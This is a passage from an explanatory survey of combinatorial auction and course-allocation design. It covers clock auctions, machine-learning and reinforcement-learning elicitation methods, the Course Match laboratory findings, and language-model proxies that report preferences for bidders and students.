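| 4 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | A and B | C | Nothing |

In round 4 the two requests fit together and use every slot, so these are clearing prices and the division is efficient. Neither airline had to state a value. The auctioneer was a little lucky, because Airline 2 does not mind which slot it gets, and if Airline 2 had asked for A or B in round 4, prices would have kept rising.

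### The combinatorial clock auction

The best-known auction of this kind is the combinatorial clock auction, which Lawrence Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Paul Milgrom proposed in 2006. It has two phases. In the clock phase, the auctioneer raises the price of every over-demanded item by a fixed percentage, often 5 per cent, until no item is over-demanded. In the supplementary round, bidders bid on further bundles of their choice. The auctioneer then looks at all the bids from both phases and accepts the compatible set with the highest total, taking at most one bid from each bidder.

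The clock can stop at a bad division, so it helps to look back at earlier bids. In the earlier example, Airline 1 will pay 3 for two slots together but nothing for one, and Airline 2 will pay 2 for either slot. Once the two prices add up to more than 3, Airline 1 drops out, Airline 2 takes one slot, and nobody wants the other. But Airline 1 has already offered nearly 3 for the pair, and Airline 2 has offered only about 1.5 for a single slot. The auctioneer can therefore give both slots to Airline 1, which is the best division.

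This repair is unreliable, because a clock bid shows only that a bundle is worth at least its price at the time. Soumalias and colleagues give an example with two items, X and Y. One bidder values X at 400 and Y at 2, and needs only one of them. The other values X at 1.1 and Y at nothing. At a price of 1 for each item, both ask for X. When the price of X rises to 1.2, only the first bidder still wants it, and the auctioneer would give it X, which is the best result. If the auctioneer then raises the price of X to 401, the first bidder asks for Y at a price of 1. The auctioneer can combine that bid with the second bidder's earlier bid of 1 for X, and the total of 2 beats the first bidder's bid of 1.2 for X. The extra round therefore reduces the total value of the allocation from 400 to 3.1.

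The problem also arises in less extreme cases than a jump from 1.2 to 401, which no real clock would make. In simulations of a Canadian spectrum auction, the average efficiency of the clock phase fell by more than seven percentage points as the rounds went on. Extra rounds cannot lower efficiency if bidders use the supplementary round to state their full values for every bundle they asked for earlier.

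The format also takes a lot of work. Canada's 2014 auction of 700 MHz spectrum lasted 108 rounds over 22 business days (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026, *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Its 98 licences could be combined into about 3 × 10^29 bundles. Each bidder could submit at most 500 bids, and several reached that limit, according to *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Brero, Lubin and Seuken, 2021). An auctioneer can save rounds by raising prices faster, by up to 10 per cent at a time, but may then overshoot the clearing prices. A later section explains how the activity and payment rules of clock auctions affect how honestly companies bid.

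### Item prices or bundle prices

The clock auction's prices are linear, so a bundle costs the sum of its items' prices. David Parkes's iBundle, an ascending auction from 1999, updates prices on bundles instead. In the two-slot example, this would let the auctioneer charge 2 for a single slot without charging 4 for the pair.

The drawback of bundle prices is their number. With M items and n bidders, linear prices take M numbers, bundle prices take 2^M, and bundle prices that differ between bidders take n × 2^M (Lahaie and Lubin, 2026, *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming*). Even when the auctioneer can send bundle prices as a short XOR list, bidders have more to take in than with linear prices. Lahaie and Lubin also cite simulations and laboratory experiments in which auctions with linear prices needed fewer rounds and were more robust to bidders who did not bid sincerely. Designers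 therefore often accept that linear clearing prices may not exist, and look for other ways to find a good allocation.

### Asking about the most promising division

The clock's pricing rule uses very little of what bidders reveal. It reacts to the latest requests and ignores what they imply about other bundles. Brero, Lubin and Seuken's auction, which they call MLCA, uses machine learning to draw those inferences. It asks value queries and posts no prices:

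1. Ask each bidder to value some randomly chosen bundles.
2. For each bidder, fit a model that predicts its value for every bundle.
3. Find the division of the items with the highest total predicted value.
4. Ask each bidder what its bundle in that division is worth, then return to step 2.

The process stops when each bidder has answered a set number of queries. The auctioneer then chooses the best allocation of the items using only the values bidders have reported. A poor model can waste queries, but nobody wins a bundle because of a wrong prediction.

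Suppose Airline 1 has said that A is worth 2 and that A and B together are worth 10. The simplest model, linear regression, attributes the difference to B and predicts that B alone is worth 8. If the most promising division based on that prediction gives Airline 1 only B, the auctioneer asks Airline 1 what B is worth and discovers the error when it answers 3. Unlike the exact learning algorithms described earlier, these models don't have to be right about every bundle.

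Step 3 also ensures that the bundles in each round fit together. In a clock auction, by contrast, bidders often ask for overlapping bundles or leave some items unwanted, so the auctioneer may struggle to combine their bids into a good allocation.

The choice of model is a compromise between accuracy and speed, because the software has to solve step 3 hundreds of times. Brero and colleagues compared four versions of support vector regression, a standard method for fitting curves to data. Two of the more flexible versions predicted values slightly better than a quadratic one, which captures interactions between pairs of items. But the quadratic version achieved higher efficiency, because the software could find the best division under that model much faster.

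They tested MLCA on the global synergy, local synergy and multi-region models from the Spectrum Auction Test Suite, a program that generates artificial bidders. Later studies also use its single-region model:

| Model | Licences | Bidders | How licences interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy (GSVM) | 18 | 7 | Each further licence of interest raises a bundle's value by a percentage |
| Local synergy (LSVM) | 18 | 6 | Licences for nearby areas are complements |
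| Single region (SRVM) | 29, of 3 kinds | 7 | Imitates British 4G auctions |
| Multi-region (MRVM) | 98, of 42 kinds | 10 | Imitates Canada's 2014 auction |

In the Canadian model, MLCA reached 96.4 per cent efficiency with 500 value queries per bidder, compared with 94.2 per cent for the clock auction. In the global synergy model, MLCA reached perfect efficiency with 100 queries, and the clock auction was also perfectly efficient. The clock auction did slightly better in the local synergy model, where the quadratic method fitted the bidders' valuations poorly.

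### Better models of bidders

Neural networks can fit more complicated valuations, but with only a hundred answers to learn from, an ordinary network may predict that an extra item makes a bundle worth less. Monotone-value neural networks (MVNNs) rule this out. Each unit in the network adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights that are never negative, and adds a constant that is never positive. The result goes through the function

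φ(z) = min(t, max(0, z))

which replaces negative numbers with 0 and anything above a cut-off t with t. Every step either increases or stays the same when an input increases, so adding an item cannot lower the prediction.

Airline 3 from an earlier section, which would pay 10 for A and B together or 6 for C, shows how such a network can represent both complements and substitutes. Let A, B and C be 1 if the airline gets that slot and 0 otherwise, and let every cut-off be 1:

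- **Pair:** p = φ(A + B − 1), which is 1 only if the airline has both A and B.
- **Either:** e = φ(p + C), which is 1 if it has the pair, C or both.
- **Value:** 4p + 6e.

The pair gives 4 + 6 = 10 and C alone gives 6. All three slots also give 10, because the cut-off stops e from rising above 1. Weissteiner and colleagues explain that a large enough MVNN can represent any valuation that satisfies free disposal and values the empty bundle at zero. So the restriction on the weights excludes only valuations that the auctioneer had already ruled out.

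Weissteiner and colleagues then addressed another weakness of MLCA. An auctioneer who always asks about the division with the highest predicted welfare may keep returning to similar divisions and never try a better one. Suppose the predicted welfare is 12 for a familiar division and 11 for an unfamiliar one, but the first could be worth at most 12.5 and the second as much as 15. Under MLCA, the auctioneer would ask about the familiar division, whereas under their auction, BOCA, the auctioneer goes by the upper estimates and asks about the unfamiliar one. If that division turns out to be worth only 9, its estimate falls and the auctioneer asks about others.

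The optimistic figures come from a second network for each bidder. Free disposal gives an upper bound on a bundle's value, because no bundle can be worth more than a larger bundle that contains it. But this bound is often far too high, and it can jump when a single item is added to a bundle the bidder has already valued. An auctioneer relying on it would keep asking about old bundles with one item added. BOCA's second network produces estimates between the ordinary prediction and the upper bound. These estimates stay close to the reported values for bundles the bidder has already valued, and rise further above the ordinary prediction for bundles that are very different.

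The table compares these methods after each bidder has answered 100 value queries. Efficiency loss is the gap between the maximum welfare and the welfare of the final allocation, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Model | Random queries | Ordinary network | MVNN | BOCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local synergy | 31.73 | 2.91 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Single region | 28.56 | 1.13 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Multi-region | 48.79 | 9.05 | 8.16 | 7.77 |

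Using any reasonable model to choose the questions gives by far the largest improvement. MVNNs further reduce the loss in all three cases. BOCA's additional gain is statistically clear only in the single-region model. In the Canadian model, BOCA did no better than an ordinary clock auction, whose loss was 7.53 per cent.

All these designs train each bidder's model on that bidder's answers alone. *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants* (Maruo and Kashima, 2024) links the networks so that one bidder's answers can improve predictions about similar bidders. In the paper's simulations, this raised efficiency with 196 items and more than 30 bidders, where separate models would have to learn the same patterns many times.

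### Learning from demand queries

Real spectrum auctions seldom begin with value queries, because companies find it hard to put exact values on bundles that someone else has chosen. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Soumalias, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2023) therefore keeps the clock format and changes only how the auctioneer sets prices. After 20 rounds of ordinary price increases, or 50 in the Canadian model, its design, ML-CCA, trains an MVNN for each bidder and uses the networks to choose the next prices.

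The answer to a demand query shows which bundle a bidder would buy at the posted prices, but not how much the bidder values it. The software therefore compares the bidder's choice with the bundle that the network predicts the bidder would choose at those prices. Suppose each slot costs 3 and Airline 1 asks for A and B. If the network predicts a value of 8 for A and B and 9 for A and C, the predicted surplus is 2 for A and B and 3 for A and C, so the network predicts the wrong choice. The error is the difference in surplus, which is 1, and training changes the network's weights to reduce it. Even when the error is zero for every answer, and the network is consistent with everything the bidder has revealed, its predicted values may all be too high or too low by a similar amount, because demand queries reveal differences in value between bundles more readily than the values themselves.

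To choose prices, the software minimises

W(p) = total price of all the items + total predicted surplus of the bidders

If the predictions are correct, W is never below the maximum welfare, and it equals the maximum at clearing prices. In the three-slot auction, where the maximum is 14, a price of 3 per slot gives W = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If the slots are free, W is 0 + 11 + 4 = 15. If they cost 5 each, neither airline can gain by buying, so W is 15 + 0 + 0 = 15.

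The software finds the minimum in small steps. It raises the price of each item that too many bidders are likely to want and lowers the price of each item that too few are. This resembles the clock, except that the software uses the networks' predictions instead of asking the bidders, so it can take many steps between real rounds. To find prices at which the predicted requests do not overlap, it raises prices more sharply than it lowers them.

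In the global synergy model, ML-CCA found clearing prices in 56 of 100 simulated auctions, while the ordinary clock found them in three. ML-CCA found them in 26 auctions and the ordinary clock in none in the local synergy model, and in 13 and eight respectively in the single-region model. Neither found clearing prices in any simulation of the Canadian model. Efficiency after the clock phase rose by about eight and nine percentage points in the two synergy models and by 0.6 points in the Canadian model, but did not improve in the single-region model.

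### Why demand queries should come first

ML-CCA still fell short of BOCA in some models, and BOCA began with 40 questions about random bundles. MLHCA, a 2025 design by Soumalias and colleagues, uses both demand and value queries. It starts with 40 demand queries, first at prices that rise as in a clock auction and then at learned prices. If the market has not cleared by then, it asks up to 60 value queries, chosen much as in MLCA.

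The order matters because the auctioneer initially does not know which bundles a bidder cares about. One demand query can reveal a bundle that would take many thousands of value queries to find, as in the earlier example of a hidden bundle. Demand queries can also end the auction early if they lead to clearing prices, which prove that a division is efficient, whereas value queries may find the best division without proving it.

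Soumalias and colleagues also argue that early demand queries are easier to answer. A company can often see that a licence is not worth its price without knowing the licence's exact value, but it may have no idea what a random collection of licences is worth. The argument is plausible, but it relies on common sense and conversations with practitioners. They acknowledge that researchers have done little to measure the mental effort of answering such queries.

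Their learning experiments give more direct support. They trained networks to predict the valuation of a national bidder in the Canadian model, then tested them on the bundles that this bidder would choose at random prices. The average error was 23.6 per cent of a typical bundle's value with 60 random value queries, 12.8 per cent with 60 demand queries, and 4.4 per cent with 40 demand queries and 20 value queries. The network learned from demand queries which bundles were attractive, and value queries corrected the overall level of its predictions. The mixture was not always the best in the simpler models, and in the single-region model value queries alone gave the most accurate predictions.

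### Why demand queries are not enough

Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions, no set of demand queries can achieve more than slightly over half the maximum welfare. Their main example has ten identical units, all at the same price. Bidder 1 values any number of units from one to ten at 100. Bidder 2 values x units at 9x + x²/25, so nine units are worth 84.24 and ten are worth 94. The best division gives one unit to bidder 1 and nine to bidder 2, for a welfare of 184.24.

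Bidder 2 will never ask for nine units, because it prefers ten at any price below 9.40 per unit and none at any higher price. The auctioneer can therefore satisfy only one of the two bidders, and the better choice yields 100, about 54 per cent of the maximum. More rounds do not help, and neither does asking bidders for their true values for the bundles they requested. With more units and slightly different valuations, the share can get arbitrarily close to 50 per cent.

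This is consistent with the earlier result that demand queries can replace a value query. That method puts a prohibitive price on every unwanted item. Here, the auctioneer would have to make one unit very expensive and the other nine cheap, which is impossible because identical units share a price. The restriction is realistic, since spectrum auctions often sell interchangeable licences at a shared price.

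The auctioneer can find the best division with one value query, chosen using the answers to the demand queries. Those answers show that bidder 1 will pay about 100 for its first unit and almost nothing for more, and that bidder 2 switches from ten units to none at a price of 9.40 per unit. A network that fits bidder 2's answers with a straight line predicts that nine units are worth 84.60 to bidder 2. This is slightly too high, but the best division, one unit for bidder 1 and nine for bidder 2, still has the highest predicted value. The auctioneer asks bidder 2 for its value for nine units, gets the answer 84.24, and can then choose that division.

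### The bridge bid

Switching from demand queries to value queries can make the auctioneer abandon a good allocation, because it compares bidders' full values with an old price. In the example with items X and Y, after two rounds the auctioneer plans to give X to the first bidder, based on an offer of 1.2. If it now asks the first bidder to value Y and the second to value X, the answers are 2 and 1.1. Their total of 3.1 is higher than 1.2, so the auctioneer abandons a division that is really worth 400.

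MLHCA avoids this with a "bridge bid". Before any other value query, the auctioneer asks each bidder how much it values the bundle it would win if the auction stopped at that point. In the example, the first bidder says that X is worth 400, and the auctioneer keeps that division. Later answers can lead the auctioneer to replace it only with a division that is at least as good, so efficiency cannot fall below the level reached with the demand queries.

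In the Canadian model, the first value query without a bridge bid reduced average efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and efficiency took 20 value queries to recover. The drop was large because competition in this model is weak, which keeps prices far below the bidders' true values.

### Results with 100 queries

The table gives the average efficiency loss, in per cent, after 100 queries per bidder. MLHCA used up to 40 demand queries and 60 value queries, BOCA used only value queries, and the other two used only demand queries.

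| Model | MLHCA | BOCA | ML-CCA | Clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global synergy | 0.00 | Not tested | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| Local synergy | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| Single region | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Multi-region (Canada) | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

MLHCA's result in the Canadian model matters more than its result in the local synergy model, which Soumalias and colleagues emphasise. The Canadian model is the most realistic, and earlier learned auctions had barely improved on the clock auction there. MLHCA gained more than two percentage points on each rival, and because the real auction raised $5.27 billion, each point is worth at least $50 million. In the local synergy model, MLHCA cut BOCA's loss by a factor of ten, but this was a gain of only 0.35 percentage points.

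MLHCA also needed fewer queries to reach a given level of efficiency. In the Canadian model, it passed BOCA's final efficiency after 54 queries and ML-CCA's after 74. Asking value queries before demand queries, instead of after them, increased the efficiency loss by up to five percentage points.

The ordinary clock auction can achieve similar results in the smaller models if bidders do more work. After the clock phase, every bidder would have to accurately report its values for all the bundles it requested and for its 100 most profitable bundles at the final prices. The auction then loses nothing in the global synergy and single-region models and 0.24 per cent in the local synergy model. But this takes more than 200 queries in total, and finding the most profitable bundles is hard. In the Canadian model, the auction still loses 6.82 per cent with these reports.

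MLHCA also has drawbacks. In the Canadian model, it collected payments equal to 28 per cent of the maximum welfare, compared with 42 per cent for BOCA under the same payment rule. The amount losing bidders would have paid determines what the winners pay, and demand queries at low prices reveal little about it. A government that aims to maximise welfare may not mind, but a seller who wants revenue might prefer BOCA. Each simulated Canadian auction also took about a week on one processor. This would be tolerable in practice, since spectrum auctions rarely have more than two rounds a day.

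### When the most promising prices are a poor question

ML-CCA posts the prices that seem most likely to clear the market immediately. A Bayesian auction by Brero, Sébastien Lahaie and Sven Seuken works similarly. It keeps a probability distribution over the bidders' values, updates it after each answer, and posts the prices that look closest to clearing the market. In one set of simulations, the Bayesian auction needed 4.5 rounds on average, while a conventional price rule needed 21.3, even though the researchers gave the conventional rule the best of 100 step sizes for each auction, chosen after seeing the results.

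Paul Tosta and colleagues show that a price with a lower chance of clearing the market can still be a better question. In their example there is one item and two bidders, whose values take one of three forms:

| Case | Probability | Bidder 1's value | Bidder 2's value | Prices that clear the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Middle | 35% | 4 | 3 | 3 to 4 |
| High | 40% | 6 | 5 | 5 to 6 |

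The Bayesian rule starts with a price of 5 because the high case is the most likely. If neither bidder wants the item at that price, the case must be low or middle. The rule next tries 3 and then, if necessary, 1. The expected number of rounds is 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.85.

A price of about 3.5 has only a 35 per cent chance of clearing the market, but a failure reveals which case is true. If nobody wants the item, values are low, and the auctioneer can try 1.5. If both bidders want it, values are high, and the auctioneer can try 5.5. The expected number of rounds is 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 2 = 1.65.

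The gap can be much wider. Paul Tosta and colleagues construct auctions with K possible cases in which the greedy rule, which always chooses the price most likely to clear, takes (K + 2)/3 rounds on average. Splitting the remaining cases in half each round takes at most log₂(K + 1) rounds, rounded up. With 100 cases, the greedy rule averages 34 rounds, while halving takes at most seven. Tosta and colleagues designed these auctions to make the greedy rule perform badly, so the result does not show how many extra rounds it takes in typical auctions.

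Their system, FastCombo, learns to plan ahead by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a reward. It trains on simulated auctions. In the one-item experiment it loses one point per round, so it learns to favour questions that shorten the rest of the auction. All five versions they trained opened with a price between 3.43 and 3.63 and achieved the best possible average of 1.65 rounds. The Bayesian rule's result depends on how heavily it is set to penalise prices that narrowly miss. With a milder penalty, it would open with a price of 4 and also average 1.65 rounds.

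Planning ahead did not generally save rounds in larger tests with ten bidders and twelve items. The table compares FastCombo with the Bayesian auction in four kinds of simulated market. The round counts include only auctions that all the tested methods cleared.

| Market | FastCombo cleared | Bayesian cleared | FastCombo rounds | Bayesian rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | 68.7% | 71.3% | 6.59 | 3.45 |
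| Paths | 95.1% | 95.5% | 7.95 | 4.54 |
| Regions | 94.2% | 95.5% | 4.80 | 3.32 |
| Scheduling | 97.6% | 98.4% | 4.64 | 4.86 |

FastCombo's advantage here was speed. Once trained, it took 5 to 35 milliseconds per auction to choose prices, while the Bayesian auction took roughly 300 to 900 times as long. That is still at most about half a minute per auction. When companies take half a day to answer each query, saving one round matters far more than saving half a minute of computation. FastCombo's speed would matter more in automated markets, where software answers immediately.

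FastCombo also solves a much narrower problem than MLHCA. Each bidder wants one bundle, and the auctioneer knows in advance which bundle that is but not its value. This leaves out most of the preference bottleneck, because in an auction of thirty items each bidder has one value to reveal instead of about a billion.

### Bidders who never make mistakes

In all these simulations, bidders answer truthfully and without error. A computer that knows a bidder's entire valuation finds the best bundle at each set of prices. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which human participants answering demand queries tended to consider only a few bundles they had picked before the auction, and efficiency fell by 4 to 11 per cent. By comparison, MLHCA's advantage over BOCA, ML-CCA and the clock auction in the Canadian model was at most three percentage points.

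The learned auctions also had an advantage that a real auctioneer would lack. Soumalias and colleagues tuned the networks for each type of bidder on other simulated bidders of the same type. FastCombo trained on millions of rounds from the same generators that produced its tests. A government rarely sells a given band of spectrum, and only a handful of companies buy it, so there is no large collection of similar auctions to learn from. The government could tune the software on artificial bidders, but the software might then choose poor questions for companies whose valuations follow a different pattern.

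## How accurately do people answer, and can language models answer for them?

Unlike the simulated bidders in the previous section, real people have to work out their valuations and express them in a form the mechanism accepts. Some of the best evidence on how well they do this comes from a business school that wanted a better way to allocate course places.

### Scoring courses

The Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania has used Course Match since 2013 to assign courses to its MBA students, who do not pay for places. Each student gives courses scores of up to 100 and can add a positive or negative adjustment for taking two particular courses together. A schedule's value is the sum of its courses' scores and any adjustments. For example, a student who scores two accounting courses at 50 and 41 but wants only one of them can enter −91 for the pair, so that together they add nothing.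 If there are 25 courses and each schedule has five, a student can enter up to 25 scores and 300 adjustments instead of ranking about 50,000 schedules.

The system gives every student nearly the same budget of artificial money and looks for course prices at which demand roughly matches the number of seats. It then buys each student the affordable schedule with the highest total score. Small differences between budgets break ties. If two students want the last seat in a course more than anything else, and one has 5,000 points and the other 5,001, a price of 5,001 gives the seat to the second student. Because the software chooses the schedule, a mistake in a student's scores can lead directly to a worse one.

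### How often students contradicted themselves

*Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2016) describes a laboratory test of the system before Wharton adopted it. In most laboratory studies of markets, experimenters assign participants artificial values and pay them accordingly. The experimenters know the right answers, but the participants never have to work out what they want. To test that step, Budish and Kessler used students' real preferences and checked their scores against their direct choices.

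In 2011, 132 Wharton MBA students chose from 25 real course sections for the coming term, once with Course Match and once with Wharton's existing system, an auction in which students bid points for courses. They had ten minutes to enter their scores for Course Match. Afterwards they compared up to 19 pairs of complete schedules, saying which they preferred and how strongly. Budish and Kessler treated these comparisons as the students' true preferences.

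The scores contradicted 15.6 per cent of the 1,661 choices, and 7.9 per cent of those in which the student strongly preferred one schedule. About three quarters of the students had at least one contradiction, but most contradictions were small. The median gap between the two schedules' totals was 38 points, and only 2.4 per cent of all comparisons had a contradiction of more than 100 points, the most that one course can score.

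Students entered an average of only 1.08 adjustments for pairs of courses, out of a possible 300, and at least half of the students entered none. They also scored only about half of the 25 courses, perhaps because the instructions recommended scoring at least 12.

Students found it harder to say how much they liked each course than to put courses in order. A schedule with a student's first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth favourite courses has a higher total score than one with the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth, whatever the exact scores are. But the exact scores determine whether a schedule with the first, second, eighth, ninth and tenth favourites beats one with the third to the seventh. Students' choices between schedules contradicted their reported scores more often when the exact scores mattered, by 21 percentage points. These comparisons also tended to be closer, but contradictions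 were still 15 points more common after Budish and Kessler allowed for the gap between the total scores.

Wharton's staff expected some students to want a class every day from Monday to Thursday, or no long gaps between classes. The form could not capture either preference because students could score only single courses and pairs. Contradictions were about six percentage points more common when the lower-scoring schedule had one of these features and the other schedule lacked it, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

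The direct choices contain errors too. The first and last questions both asked students whether they preferred their Course Match schedule or their auction schedule, with the positions on the screen swapped. Of the 115 students whose two schedules differed, 17 changed their answer. Some of them may have been indifferent, but the survey didn't offer that option. If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, 17 reversals would imply an error rate of about 8 per cent. Some of the contradictions between choices and scores therefore probably come from mistakes in the choices.

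### What the mistakes cost

The table shows which system did better for each student, judged first by the student's direct choices and then by the scores. For the remaining students, neither system was clearly better. A student envies another if they would rather have the other's schedule.

| Measure | Judged by | Course Match better | Auction better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred schedule | Direct choices | 56 | 42 |
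| Preferred schedule | Scores | 79 | 35 |
| Less envy | Direct choices | 40 | 23 |
| Less envy | Scores | 35 | 4 |

Course Match led the auction by 14 students, which could be chance (p = 0.094 in a one-sided test). The result looks stronger by session, since Course Match won six of the eight sessions and tied the other two. If the scores had been accurate, it would have led by 44 students. Budish and Kessler regard the figures based on scores as an upper limit on what better reporting could achieve. Course Match picks schedules to maximise those same scores, so judging it by them favours it.

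The students also had no stake in the result, because they would not take the schedules they chose in the laboratory. They might have made fewer mistakes with more at stake and more than ten minutes. Wharton responded to the findings by training students to express the strength of their preferences. It also lengthened an on-screen list of each student's highest-scoring schedules, which helps students notice when their scores rank schedules in the wrong order.

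### Bidders who consider only a few bundles

Leaving options out also makes combinatorial auctions less efficient. *On the impact of package selection in combinatorial auctions* (Scheffel, Ziegler and Bichler, 2012) reports laboratory tests of three auction formats, including the combinatorial clock auction. In all three, bidders' early focus on a small number of bundles caused more inefficiency than their strategies or the auction rules.

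A short list of bundles does not always reduce efficiency. *Ascending Prices and Package Bidding* (Kagel, Lien and Milgrom) identifies the bundles that matter for efficiency and shows that an auction reaches an efficient result if bidders bid aggressively on those bundles and losing bidders bid up to their limits. But a bidder cannot tell which bundles matter without knowing what its rivals want. In the three-slot auction, suppose Airline 1 considers only two bundles, A with C and all three slots together. The best division that includes Airline 1 then gives it A and C and gives Airline 2 B, for a welfare of 13. The maximum is 14, but reaching it requires Airline 1 to bid on A and B together.

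If a bidder answers a demand query after checking only five bundles, the answer shows only that the bidder prefers the chosen bundle to the other four. This weakens one of the main arguments for demand queries, which is that each answer rules out every other bundle as a better choice. An auctioneer who trains a model on such answers will also wrongly infer that the bundles the bidder never considered are unattractive.

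### Correcting the scores with comparisons

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) proposes a remedy called MLCM, which adds comparison questions to Course Match. Students fill in the usual form, and the software uses their scores to train a model of each student, using the monotone neural networks (MVNNs) from the previous section. It also estimates course prices. It then shows each student pairs of schedules, asks which one in each pair they prefer, and retrains the model with the answers. Answering is optional, and students don't have to wait for one another as bidders do in an auction.

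In one of the paper's examples, a student wants two of four courses and can afford any pair except courses 1 and 2. The form contains small errors, and the software uses a simple additive model.

| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 | Course 4 | Best affordable pair according to these values | True value of that pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 85 | 70 | 50 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |
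| Scores on the form | 75 | 77 | 42 | 45 | 2 and 4 | 110 |
| Model after one answer | 80 | 72 | 42 | 45 | 1 and 4 | 125 |
| Model after two answers | 80 | 72 | 47 | 40 | 1 and 3 | 135 |

The software first asks the student to choose between the two affordable pairs with the highest predicted totals, 2 with 4 and 1 with 4. The student prefers 1 with 4, so the model raises its value for course 1 and lowers its value for course 2. The student then prefers 1 with 3 to 1 with 4, so the model corrects its ranking of courses 3 and 4. The model's values are still wrong, but it now picks the right pair.

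For longer series of questions, the software keeps a sorted list of the schedules a student has already compared. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that is not yet on the list, then uses binary search to place it. If the student prefers the new schedule to the middle one on the list, they must also prefer it to every schedule ranked below the middle one. Twenty-five answers are enough to sort at least ten schedules, which gives the order of 45 pairs.

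The simulations had 100 students, 25 courses and enough seats to meet 125 per cent of total demand. Soumalias and colleagues set the simulated students' errors on the form to match those in Budish and Kessler's experiment. The table gives utility as a percentage of what the average student would get if the system had complete and accurate preferences for everyone.

| Method | Average student | Worst-off student |
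|---|---|---|
| Course Match, with errors on the form | 79.3 | 41.5 |
| MLCM, 10 comparisons | 87.6 | 52.2 |
| MLCM, 20 comparisons | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| MLCM, 20 random comparisons | 80.9 | 44.1 |
| Course Match, no errors on the form | 98.8 | 72.7 |

Twenty well-chosen comparisons raised average utility by 13.7 per cent, while twenty random ones barely raised it. In a later simulation with unlimited seats, twenty comparisons increased the value of students' schedules by 14.2 per cent. The last row suggests that the limits on what people can express on the form do little harm compared with the mistakes they make when filling it in. But this depends on the simulated preferences, which scores and pairwise adjustments describe well; none of the simulated students, for example, wanted a class every day.

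The size of the gain depends on why students leave courses blank on the form. The simulation assumes that a student who leaves a course blank likes it but forgot to score it. Real students may leave a course blank because they don't want it, or because they have already scored the recommended 12. Matching the simulation to the rate and size of contradictions in the laboratory reduces this problem but does not remove it.

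The main results also assume that students never make a mistake when comparing schedules. When 16 per cent of the answers were wrong, ten comparisons raised average utility by 6.2 per cent instead of 10.5 per cent. The repeated question in the laboratory implies an error rate of about 8 per cent, which would probably lead to a gain between those two figures. MLCM's questions may be harder, though, because they concentrate on schedules near the top of the student's list.

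### Proxies that hold a conversation

Answering even 20 comparisons takes some effort, and the answers leave out what a person could explain in a sentence. Huang and colleagues therefore built proxies that use a language model to question bidders. These proxies take part in Lahaie and Parkes's auction and are compared with a classical proxy that uses the XOR learning algorithm described earlier. An interaction is one exchange between a bidder and its proxy.

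| Proxy | Interactions needed for 75% efficiency |
|---|---|
| Classical XOR learning | About 10 |
| Language model chooses the questions | About 10 |
| Language model also fills in missing values | 4 |
| Language model also begins with an open question | 2 |

The improvement came from letting the language model guess the values of bundles that the bidder had not mentioned. The proxy reduces each guess by a quarter, because a guess that is too high can inflate the prices and leave the bidder paying more than a bundle is worth. Letting the model choose the questions made little difference.

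One of the simulated bidders, Cecilia, is a digital artist bidding on tablets, headphones and styluses. When the proxy asks what she wants and how much she would pay, she says she mainly wants the Apple Pencil Pro, for up to $120, and would consider bundles that include an iPad. A classical proxy would need several value queries to discover that headphones add no value for her. A language model can guess this from that one sentence because its training text includes a lot about how artists use tablets.

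The guesses are not accurate enough to guarantee an efficient result, so Huang and colleagues also designed a hybrid. For the first ten rounds it works like the proxy with the open question. It then switches to exact XOR learning and reduces the guessed values by 5 per cent in each further round, so the bidder's own answers gradually replace them. After 50 interactions, the hybrid's estimates were closer to the bidders' true values than the classical proxy's in all three scenarios. But the classical proxy needed about ten fewer interactions to learn a valuation exactly, because some of the language model's questions did little to help with that.

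These tests were small, with three scenarios (electronics, preserves, and scooters and bicycles) of six items each, and 27 simulated people bidding in groups of three. Six items make only 63 bundles, so the language model can estimate the value of every bundle separately. With thirty items this would be impractical, and the proxy would need another way to generalise. An efficiency of 75 per cent is also a low target. The ordinary clock auctions in the previous section lost less than 18 per cent in every simulated market, although they used far more queries.

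Counting interactions can also understate the effort of answering an open question. One simulated bidder replied with prices for one jar of jam and for two, which would have taken two value queries. Going from four interactions to two may therefore save less effort than it seems. But people may find it easier to describe what they want than to price a bundle someone else has chosen, and a count of interactions doesn't measure that either.

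### One statement instead of many answers

Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, ask even less of students. Each student fills in the Course Match form and writes one statement in ordinary language. A language model reads the statement and answers about 300 MLCM-style comparisons on the student's behalf. For example, a student could write that they want their classes close together so that they have an extra day off, which the form cannot record.

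The language model was more accurate when it analysed the schedules before choosing between them. When it simply chose between two schedules, it was right 59.6 per cent of the time, and students' gains were not statistically significant. The final version lists the courses in each schedule, then how much the student likes them, then any complements and substitutes, before choosing. This raised its accuracy to 72.3 per cent.

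With this method, the value of students' schedules rose by 19.3 per cent on average compared with using the form alone. About three quarters of students did better and a quarter did worse. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 to 26 per cent, which includes the 14.2 per cent gain from 20 comparisons that students answer themselves. A statement may therefore do about as well as 20 answers with less work, but the experiment does not establish that it does better.

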